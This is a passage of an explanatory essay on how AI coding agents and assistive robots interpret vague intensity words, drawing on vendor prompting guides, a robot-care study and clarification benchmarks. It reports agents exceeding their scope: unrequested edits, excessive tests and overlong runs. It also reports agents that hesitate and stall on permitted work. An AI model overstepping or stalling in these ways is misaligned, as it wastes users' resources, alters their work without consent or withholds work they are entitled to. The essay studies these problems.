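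The same guide still recommends "think thoroughly" as a prompt that often produces better reasoning than a plan written by hand. Thinking takes time and money but, like reading, doesn't change the user's files.

None of this is a controlled comparison, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't report how many extra searches the wording caused, how often, or in which tasks. They also benefit from the explanation that their new models are so capable that developers need to ask for less. But admitting that a model overuses tools isn't especially flattering, and telling customers how to avoid unnecessary work costs the companies some revenue, because they usually charge by the amount of text a model processes.

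A bigger difficulty is that successive models differ in several ways at once. Anthropic describes Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as "more responsive to the system prompt", which isn't the same as being more capable. A model could overuse a tool because it is more capable, because it is more thorough by default, or because it responds more strongly to emphatic wording. Only the first is the capability gap. To separate them, a researcher could run the old and new models with and without the emphatic sentence and count the searches. If the sentence added about as many searches in both models, the new model's default thoroughness would explain the excess.

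The remedies may also be short-lived. To keep Opus 4.5 and 4.6 from doing unrequested work, Anthropic suggests a long block of prompt text that includes "Don't add features" and "Don't create helpers". But the software developer Simon Willison reports, in notes on Anthropic's practices, that lists of things not to do can reduce the quality of results from the latest models. He also reports that examples in system prompts are no longer best practice for models like Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic still calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer its models in its guide. The advice seems to be based on experience with particular models and products, and some of it conflicts.

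According to the same notes, Anthropic has cut the system prompt for Claude Code by 80 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* gives a related reason for shorter prompts. It says developers spelled out each step because earlier models needed more help, but that doing this with GPT-5.5 can lead to "overly mechanical answers". Shorter prompts alone therefore don't show that companies are worried about models doing too much, which is a different fault.

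In *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic tells developers that prompts written for Fable 5 should work well without changes. The mismatch between old prompts and a new model probably depends on how much the model's habits have changed, and those habits may hardly change between closely related models.

### Wording that asks for the maximum

Some instructions state how much the developer wants. Anthropic's guide tells developers who want an impressive dashboard to ask for "as many relevant features and interactions as possible", because current models may build only what the request strictly requires, and developers shouldn't rely on them to infer more from a vague prompt.

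Like "push as hard as you can", an instruction to include as many relevant charts as possible asks for the most the agent can do. A model that builds a dashboard with forty charts has understood the words correctly, even if the developer hoped for eight. The developer has misjudged how many charts the model can produce. The word "relevant" sets the only limit, and a capable model can think of many relevant charts.

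Another sample prompt in the guide is for long tasks, which a model may otherwise end early as it nears the limit on how much text it can hold at once. It includes the sentence "Never artificially stop any task early regardless of the context remaining" and an instruction to be "as persistent and autonomous as possible". Both explicitly permit the model to continue, which makes sense as a correction for one that gives up too soon. If an agent with this prompt spends a whole night on a small job, that is poor evidence that it misread a graded word.

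OpenAI's sample wording for its latest models, in *Using GPT-6*, is similarly strong. It tells the model to persist until it has achieved the user's goal and to work autonomously except where a step is clearly destructive or irreversible. The exception limits what kind of action the agent may take but not how much work it does, so an agent could follow this instruction and still run the same harmless test five hundred times.

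These samples also show why it is hard to identify the causes of user complaints. The person who types "check this" may never have seen the developer's system prompt. If the developer used that prompt to ask for as much persistence as possible, the agent has conflicting instructions, and the user sees only that it did far too much. The chat log alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent misread the user or obeyed the developer.

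### Newer models that do too little

OpenAI's guide suggests that more capable models do not always do more and so do not always need more restraint. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI calls its most intelligent model yet, is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. It may therefore stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. OpenAI also warns that Astra may delegate to subagents (further copies of a model that work in parallel) less often than a developer wants.

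Astra may also run broader tests than a small programming change requires, and OpenAI provides wording to limit them. Because some users find the model too cautious about going ahead and others find it too thorough in checking, an adjustment that made it do more or less in general would reduce one problem and worsen the other.

Anthropic's guides similarly describe models doing both too little and too much. If a user asks "can you suggest some changes", Claude sometimes only suggests them, even when the user wanted it to make them. Opus 4.6 tends to use subagents for jobs that a simple search would handle. The guides for the newest models cover early stopping for Claude Haiku 5.5 and, for Claude Fable 5.2, finishing long tasks and "caution that builds up".

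OpenAI's remedy for hesitation is for developers to tell the model to treat phrases such as "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as instructions to do the work. This would suit someone who asks "can you fix this?", but the developer who asked "could we paginate?" might have preferred to discuss how the pages should work, and this wording would push the agent further towards building first. It wouldn't cover "why is slide 2 showing landscape", but a model trained to act on polite requests may become quicker to act on questions as well.

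Anthropic leaves the choice to the developer. Its guide offers one sample instruction for the model to make changes by default and another for it to wait for a clear request. Anthropic can hardly do otherwise when it sells the same model to thousands of businesses, because an assistant that edits without asking may suit a programmer working alone but be unacceptable to a bank.

The differences between these models suggest that training can make a very capable model either hesitant or overactive. They don't show that the gap between the model and the user is harmless. A model may ask more questions because its developer noticed that earlier versions assumed too much.

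### Longer runs with fewer corrections

Capability also affects how long an agent works before a person sees the result. Anthropic warns developers that a single hard request to Claude Fable 5 can take many minutes at higher effort settings and that autonomous runs can last for hours. It calls this one of the largest changes for teams that adopt the model.

An agent has to make more guesses in a longer run. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) calls the gap between the user's instructions and the real work a set of "unknowns", and explains that Claude settles each one by its best guess of what the user wants. If an agent guesses correctly 98 percent of the time, whatever the length of the job, and each guess is independent, a job with five guesses has about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistake, and a job with fifty has about a 64 percent chance.

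Tang and colleagues found that in 91.49 percent of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent corrected the problem only after the developer objected. The developer with the landscape slides objected in the next message, after one unwanted change. On a run of several hours, the agent might have built another forty slides in the wrong format before anyone looked. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers' continuous review can keep up as agents take on longer background work.

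Two participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey changed how they instruct agents after an agent failed. One, whose agent had gone beyond the task, began to state boundaries explicitly and to read every change before accepting it. The other now limits the agent's time and number of attempts, and requires approval before it expands the task. Neither considered the failure very serious, and both said they were likely to delegate again.

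## Trials of ways to set the intended intensity

An instructor can adjust the intensity after the agent starts. If a robot presses too lightly, its owner can say "harder". This is easier to interpret than "firmly" because it compares the next press with the current one, although the robot still has to decide how much harder to press.

### Correcting a robot while it moves

*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system for robots that physically assist people. The robot starts with a planned path that lists a position, speed and force for each point. When the person speaks, the robot pauses while a language model, GPT-4.1, turns the words into multipliers on the plan. "Go slower" halves the speed, and a plain request for more force doubles it. For phrases such as "slightly slower" or "press much harder",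 the model sets the factor itself, up to about 3 for an increase and down to about a third for a decrease.

A request can also apply to one part of the body. If someone asks for more force near the wrist, the robot doubles the force at the wrist and increases it by about 61 percent 7 cm away and about 14 percent 14 cm away. "Near" is a matter of degree too, and the researchers chose how quickly the increase shrinks with distance after pilot tests.

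The multipliers apply to the current motion, so the robot's maximum force doesn't affect them. Robots with maximum forces of 50 N and 200 N both go from 5 N to 10 N when told "harder". But the changes accumulate, and so does any error in the starting plan. The table shows what happens if a person repeats "press harder" and the robot doubles its force each time.

| | Plan starts at 5 N | Plan wrongly starts at 20 N |
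|---|---|---|
| After one correction | 10 N | 40 N |
| After two | 20 N | 80 N |
| After three | 40 N | 160 N |

The second robot always presses four times as hard as the first, although both hear the same words. Someone who wants about 12 N can get there from either plan, for instance by saying "gentler" to the second robot and then "slightly harder", but the second robot will already have pressed with 20 N. On a wall hook or a bruise, that first press may do damage.

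Requests for "much harder" raise the force faster. At a factor of 3, two such requests raise it from 5 N to 45 N, and a third raises it to 135 N, just under the guideline for clamping a hand. Wang and colleagues cap the robot's speed at 0.1 metres per second but describe no overall cap on force. The limit for a single request is also fairly loose, because they write in the prompt only that the largest increase "should be around 3.0".

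The researchers tested BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90, nearly all of whom had no experience with robots. In one task, the robot scratched the person's forearm while the person directed it to a marked spot. In another, it fed the person applesauce, starting deliberately slowly. In the third, it wiped the person's arm with a dry washcloth. Each person did each task with the full system, with a version that made changes but never spoke, and with a version that paused to listen but changed nothing.

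People could control position and speed well. With either working version, they got the scratching tool to the right place and made the feeding three to four times as fast. The robot resumed about 1.7 seconds after the person finished speaking.

When the robot gave spoken feedback, people found it more interactive and were more confident that it had understood them and that they could tell what had changed. They didn't rate their success or control significantly higher. All 18 participants preferred the version that spoke. Several didn't care much for the confirmations, such as "I'm decreasing the pressure by half", and one expected them to become annoying. Everyone liked the clarifying questions, which the robot asked after 17 percent of utterances.

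The washing task, the only one designed around force, gave the weakest evidence. People were content with the force, but they were about as content when the robot ignored every request. At least three quarters of the ratings for success were then still 5 or more out of 7, not significantly different from the ratings for the full system. Some participants reported feeling changes in pressure that the robot hadn't made. Wang and colleagues connect this to the illusion of control, in which people credit their own actions for what happens next. They didn't plot the forces, because each person could prefer a different force.

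This is a problem for any method that relies on the person to notice when the amount is wrong. A spoken confirmation helps by giving the person something to check, but it only states what the robot is set to do. A user who can't feel the difference has to trust that the robot does it.

The system also handles discomfort rather passively. If someone says "This doesn't feel good", the model is prompted to change nothing and ask an open question. Wang and colleagues wanted to let the user choose the adjustment. But if pressing too hard is the worse error, the robot should ease off first, then ask.

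### Asking before starting

Correction comes too late for some mistakes. An agent can ask how much the user wants before it begins, but only if it notices that something is missing from the instructions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real descriptions of software faults. A language model shortened each description by leaving out details, and also played a user who knew the full version.

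The six models almost never asked questions unless they were required to. When they had to ask, all six did significantly better than they had with the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89 percent as many problems as it did with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 54 percent as many.

The researchers then gave each agent either a full or a shortened description and let it choose whether to ask questions. One version of the prompt allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and another stressed that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often five of the models asked.

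| Model | Mild prompt, details missing | Mild prompt, nothing missing | Strong prompt, details missing | Strong prompt, nothing missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 percent | 8 percent | 82 percent | 3 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 percent | 0 percent | 90 percent | 36 percent |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 percent | 30 percent | 6 percent | 4 percent |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 percent | 46 percent | 94 percent | 93 percent |
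| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

The stronger prompt made Llama ask more, but it asked about as often when nothing was missing as when something was. Sonnet 4 made much better use of the prompt. Qwen 3 Coder was about as good a programmer as Sonnet 4 but never asked, which suggests that a model can be good at a task without being able to see what the user left out. These models are old now, but the differences between them are a reason not to give every agent the same prompt to ask more.

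Later tests with newer models still find both missed and unnecessary questions. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several versions of a program and asks the user about where their behavior differs, but it asks many unnecessary questions. CONTRA's method looks for questions whose answers would change what the program does. In tests with agents built on four models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, it scored best among the methods compared on a measure that penalizes both kinds of error.

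The idea also works well for graded words. Suppose an agent is told to "check these invoices thoroughly" and drafts several plans. If the plans differ only in whether it reads 3,000 invoices or all 4,000, it may as well read them all without asking. But if one plan is to correct the ledger and another is only to list the errors, a question is probably worth the bookkeeper's time.

High scores for knowing when to ask can be misleading. In *Tell Me More!*, Qian, He and colleagues (2024) built IN3, a set of requests such as "Locate the best yoga class in my city". They trained a small model to question the user first, and it correctly judged whether a request was vague more than 85 percent of the time. *CLEAT* (2026) reports 83.95 percent accuracy on IN3 for a newer method, which asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague requests. But 95 of the 108 requests in the original test set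 are vague, so an agent that always asked would score 88 percent.

Qian and colleagues also found that once the user had answered the agent's questions, the agent set itself fewer unnecessary goals and made fewer tool calls. Asking questions can therefore reduce unnecessary work as well as prevent failure, at least when the agent would otherwise try to cover several possible meanings.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (*Asking What Matters*, 2026) found that removing details from software tasks cut an agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. They then trained a small model whose only job was to ask questions before a separate agent did the programming. It asked an average of 3.0 questions per task and led to about the same success rate as GPT-5, which asked 5.1. Beyond some point, extra questions often made no difference or did harm, because the answers filled the agent's instructions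 with irrelevant material.

The trained model did better partly because it asked questions a user could answer. Questions about what the user had seen, such as an error message, were better than questions about the program's internal state. By the same logic, a robot should ask its owner whether "firmly" means as tight as a jar lid, not how many newtons it means. Hardly anyone thinks in newtons, and the volunteers in Seoul couldn't reliably produce a distance of 50 mm.

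An agent can also find some answers itself. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, with similar success. Reading first saves the user's time and leaves the code unchanged, but it makes the agent work longer. Sonnet 4 averaged 65 steps without questions and 75 with them.

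These studies mostly remove facts from instructions rather than details about how much to do. *Ambig-SWE* counts a description as incomplete if an expert couldn't solve the problem from it. But an expert told to "check thoroughly" can start at once and still do too much. One of the methods in *ClarEval* (2026) comes closer, because it replaces exact terms in programming tasks with vague ones. The simulated users also answer promptly and never get tired of questions. *LHAW* (2026) penalizes an agent for asking three or more questions that bring little improvement, but a real user might lose patience after two.

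### Effort levels and "ultrathink"

With a language model, the user or developer can also set the amount of work separately from the request. Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels for current Claude models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The level affects everything the model produces, including reasoning, replies and tool calls.

Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that the effort level is sent to the model with the prompt, and that the model learned in training how to behave at each level. At a higher level, the model reads more files, checks more of its work, gets further through a job before returning to the user, and needs more certainty before it treats the task as finished. The level isn't a fixed allowance, so even at a high level the model may stop early on an easy task because there is nothing left to do.

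The default level is meant to match "what most people would want to spend on a task". That puts it on the instructor's scale, which, as defined earlier, includes what a person expects of the agent. However, it reflects an average user rather than the one giving the instruction.

The names of the levels are graded words whose meaning depends on the model. Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test the levels again when they switch. According to Hallie, a larger model also uses more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) than a smaller one on routine work at the same level, because it does extra checking. A developer who moves to a more capable model and keeps the setting at "high" can therefore get more work than before, much as with the old prompts that said "Be THOROUGH".

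It is less clear whether a lower effort level also prevents unrequested work. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 at lower levels "scopes its work to what was asked rather than doing more than requested", and its user guide lists a scope that "expands past what you asked for" as a sign of too much effort. Anthropic gives no measurements for either claim. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 kept editing a finished program at all five of its effort levels, so lowering the level may not work for every model or every kind of unrequested work.

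Lower effort also cuts work the user wants. The same guide lists missed instructions and unfinished jobs as signs of too little effort. Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check at the low level when its prompt is long. A user can't cut only the needless checks with a single setting, so it works better for someone who wants less of everything than for someone who wants the same checks but fewer edits.

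Hallie writes that at lower effort Claude tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to work something out. A bookkeeper who lowers the setting to save money may therefore also have to answer questions that the agent could have settled by opening another file. The saving may make sense on a small budget, but the bookkeeper's time is usually worth more than the tokens.

On Claude Fable 5.2, the effort level barely changes the length of replies, and Anthropic tells developers to ask for shorter ones in the prompt. The effort level influences thinking more than the prompt's wording does. Anthropic found that telling Fable 5.2 to answer directly without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort and above.

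Claude Code once tied particular phrases to amounts of thinking. *Claude Ultrathink*, an unofficial guide, gives these approximate budgets:

| Phrase | Thinking budget |
|---|---|
| "think" | 4,000 tokens |
| "think hard" | 10,000 tokens |
| "think harder" or "ultrathink" | 32,000 tokens |

Another unofficial page, Decode Claude's *ultrathink deprecated*, lists the top budget as 31,999 tokens and shows simplified code that searched the prompt for the word "ultrathink".

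This gave graded words exact meanings, which they don't have in ordinary conversation. "Think harder" set a fixed budget, although it sounds like a request for more than last time, as "press harder" is in BRIDGE. A user who had just received 32,000 tokens of thinking and asked for harder thinking would have got the same again. According to the guide, "think about it" also triggered the 10,000-token budget, two and a half times as much as plain "think", and a user who wrote it casually wouldn't have known.

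In the current Claude Code, "ultrathink" adds an instruction to reason more deeply on that turn without changing the effort level, while "think hard" has no effect beyond its ordinary meaning. Developers can no longer set a thinking budget in tokens on Claude 4.7 and later models, which reject the request. They can still limit the total length of the output, but that limit cuts the model off even if it hasn't finished. With an advisory budget, the model tries to finish its work as it nears the limit.

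### Rules for how much work a task deserves

A developer can specify the intended intensity in the prompt with a rule based on the kind of task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* does this for subagents, which Opus 5 starts more readily than earlier models do. Its sample prompt allows delegation only for large, independent pieces of work. The model must not delegate anything it could finish "in a handful of tool calls", and it should use one subagent if one is enough.

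A rule like this refers to the task instead of the agent's abilities, so a model that can run a hundred subagents has no more reason to start them for a simple question than a model that can run three. Anthropic's sample text against overbuilding does the same for programs: "The right amount of complexity is the minimum needed for the current task." But "large", "handful" and "minimum needed" are vague too. The model has to judge the size of the task correctly before the rule can help, and a more capable model might reasonably count more work as a handful.

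Claude Code also has limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. A developer can cap how many subagents run at once, how many layers deep they can start others, and how much money a run can spend. With a limit of five at a time, an agent could still run one group of five after another all night, and only the spending limit would stop it. The spending limit doesn't control whether the agent spends the money on reading files or rewriting them.

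Separating what an agent finds from what it reports can help when a word of degree leads it to do too little. For example, if a code review prompt says "be conservative", Opus 5 may report fewer faults than the developer wanted. Anthropic suggests that developers ask the model to report everything and filter the results in a separate pass. The agent can then search thoroughly without someone having to read all of the output.

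For actions that are hard to undo, Anthropic offers rules based on the kind of action. One sample prompt encourages Claude Opus 4.6 to edit files and run tests freely, but tells it to ask before it deletes files, overwrites shared work or sends messages. This is a crude application of the decision theory described earlier, since the developer only has to list the actions for which a mistake would do serious harm, without estimating how likely each mistake is.

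The guide for Opus 5 adds that the model should make routine choices on its own and ask the user only if the request's possible meanings call for substantially different work. This rule is close to CONTRA's test for a useful question. Under the sample prompt, the model should say so in a sentence if it disagrees with the task, then do the task as asked.

Anthropic publishes these rules as advice and gives no figures for how many subagents or unwanted edits they prevent. Qu and colleagues did measure the effect of stating scope in a prompt, but it varied so much between their two experiments that developers should test any such rule on real tasks before trusting it.

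### Learning one person's scale

All of these methods start over with each request, although people presumably have lasting preferences. Someone who always asks the washing robot for more pressure would rather it started with more. BRIDGE doesn't learn this because its prompt includes only the latest exchange. It can interpret "a little bit more" but has no record of what the person chose last week. The study also gave each person only one session.

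In principle, the robot could learn from where the corrections stop. Suppose people's preferred washing forces average 12 N, with a standard deviation of 6 N, and one person's choice varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 N. If somebody settles on 20 N in the first session, the robot's best estimate of that person's usual preference is

12 + 6² / (6² + 3²) · (20 − 12) = 18.4 N

After three sessions that average 20 N, the estimate rises to about 19.4 N. The robot starts with the force people in general want and gradually gives more weight to what this person wants. The calculation doesn't use the robot's maximum force.

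In the washing task, people were satisfied with a force that hadn't changed, so when someone stops correcting a robot, they may only have stopped noticing the force. The robot might then mistake its starting force, whether 5 N or 20 N, for the person's preference. To check, it could start at different safe forces on different days and see whether the person's corrections bring it to the same force each time. It would also need a separate estimate for each task, since knowing that someone likes a firm washcloth is little help in deciding how to hold somebody's hand.

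Users calibrate effort levels themselves, by learning the agent's scale rather than having the agent learn theirs. Anthropic suggests running a familiar task at the default level, noting how long it took and how much of the result needed revision, and then repeating it one level lower. It also suggests comparing the results across three types of task. This is sensible for someone who gives an agent the same job every week, but what they learn may not apply to the next model.

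### General standards for reading requests

AI companies also publish general standards for their models' behavior. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to stay within an agreed scope.

The two standards would apply somewhat differently to "check this spreadsheet thoroughly". An agent that checks the formulas but ignores an obviously wrong date might be reading the request too literally, and one that rebuilds the spreadsheet is reading it too liberally. The constitution's wording covers intensity as well as scope, but someone has to judge what counts as too literal or too liberal. An agreed scope is easier to check if the user has listed the files the agent may change, but it doesn't limit how many times the agent can recheck them. A user who types only one sentence also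 may not have agreed to any particular scope.

The question-only test by Lim and Neo comes close to testing both standards, because an agent that edits files in response to a question has read the question too liberally and done something the user didn't agree to. But the test included no Claude model, and none of its requests depended on the meaning of a graded word.
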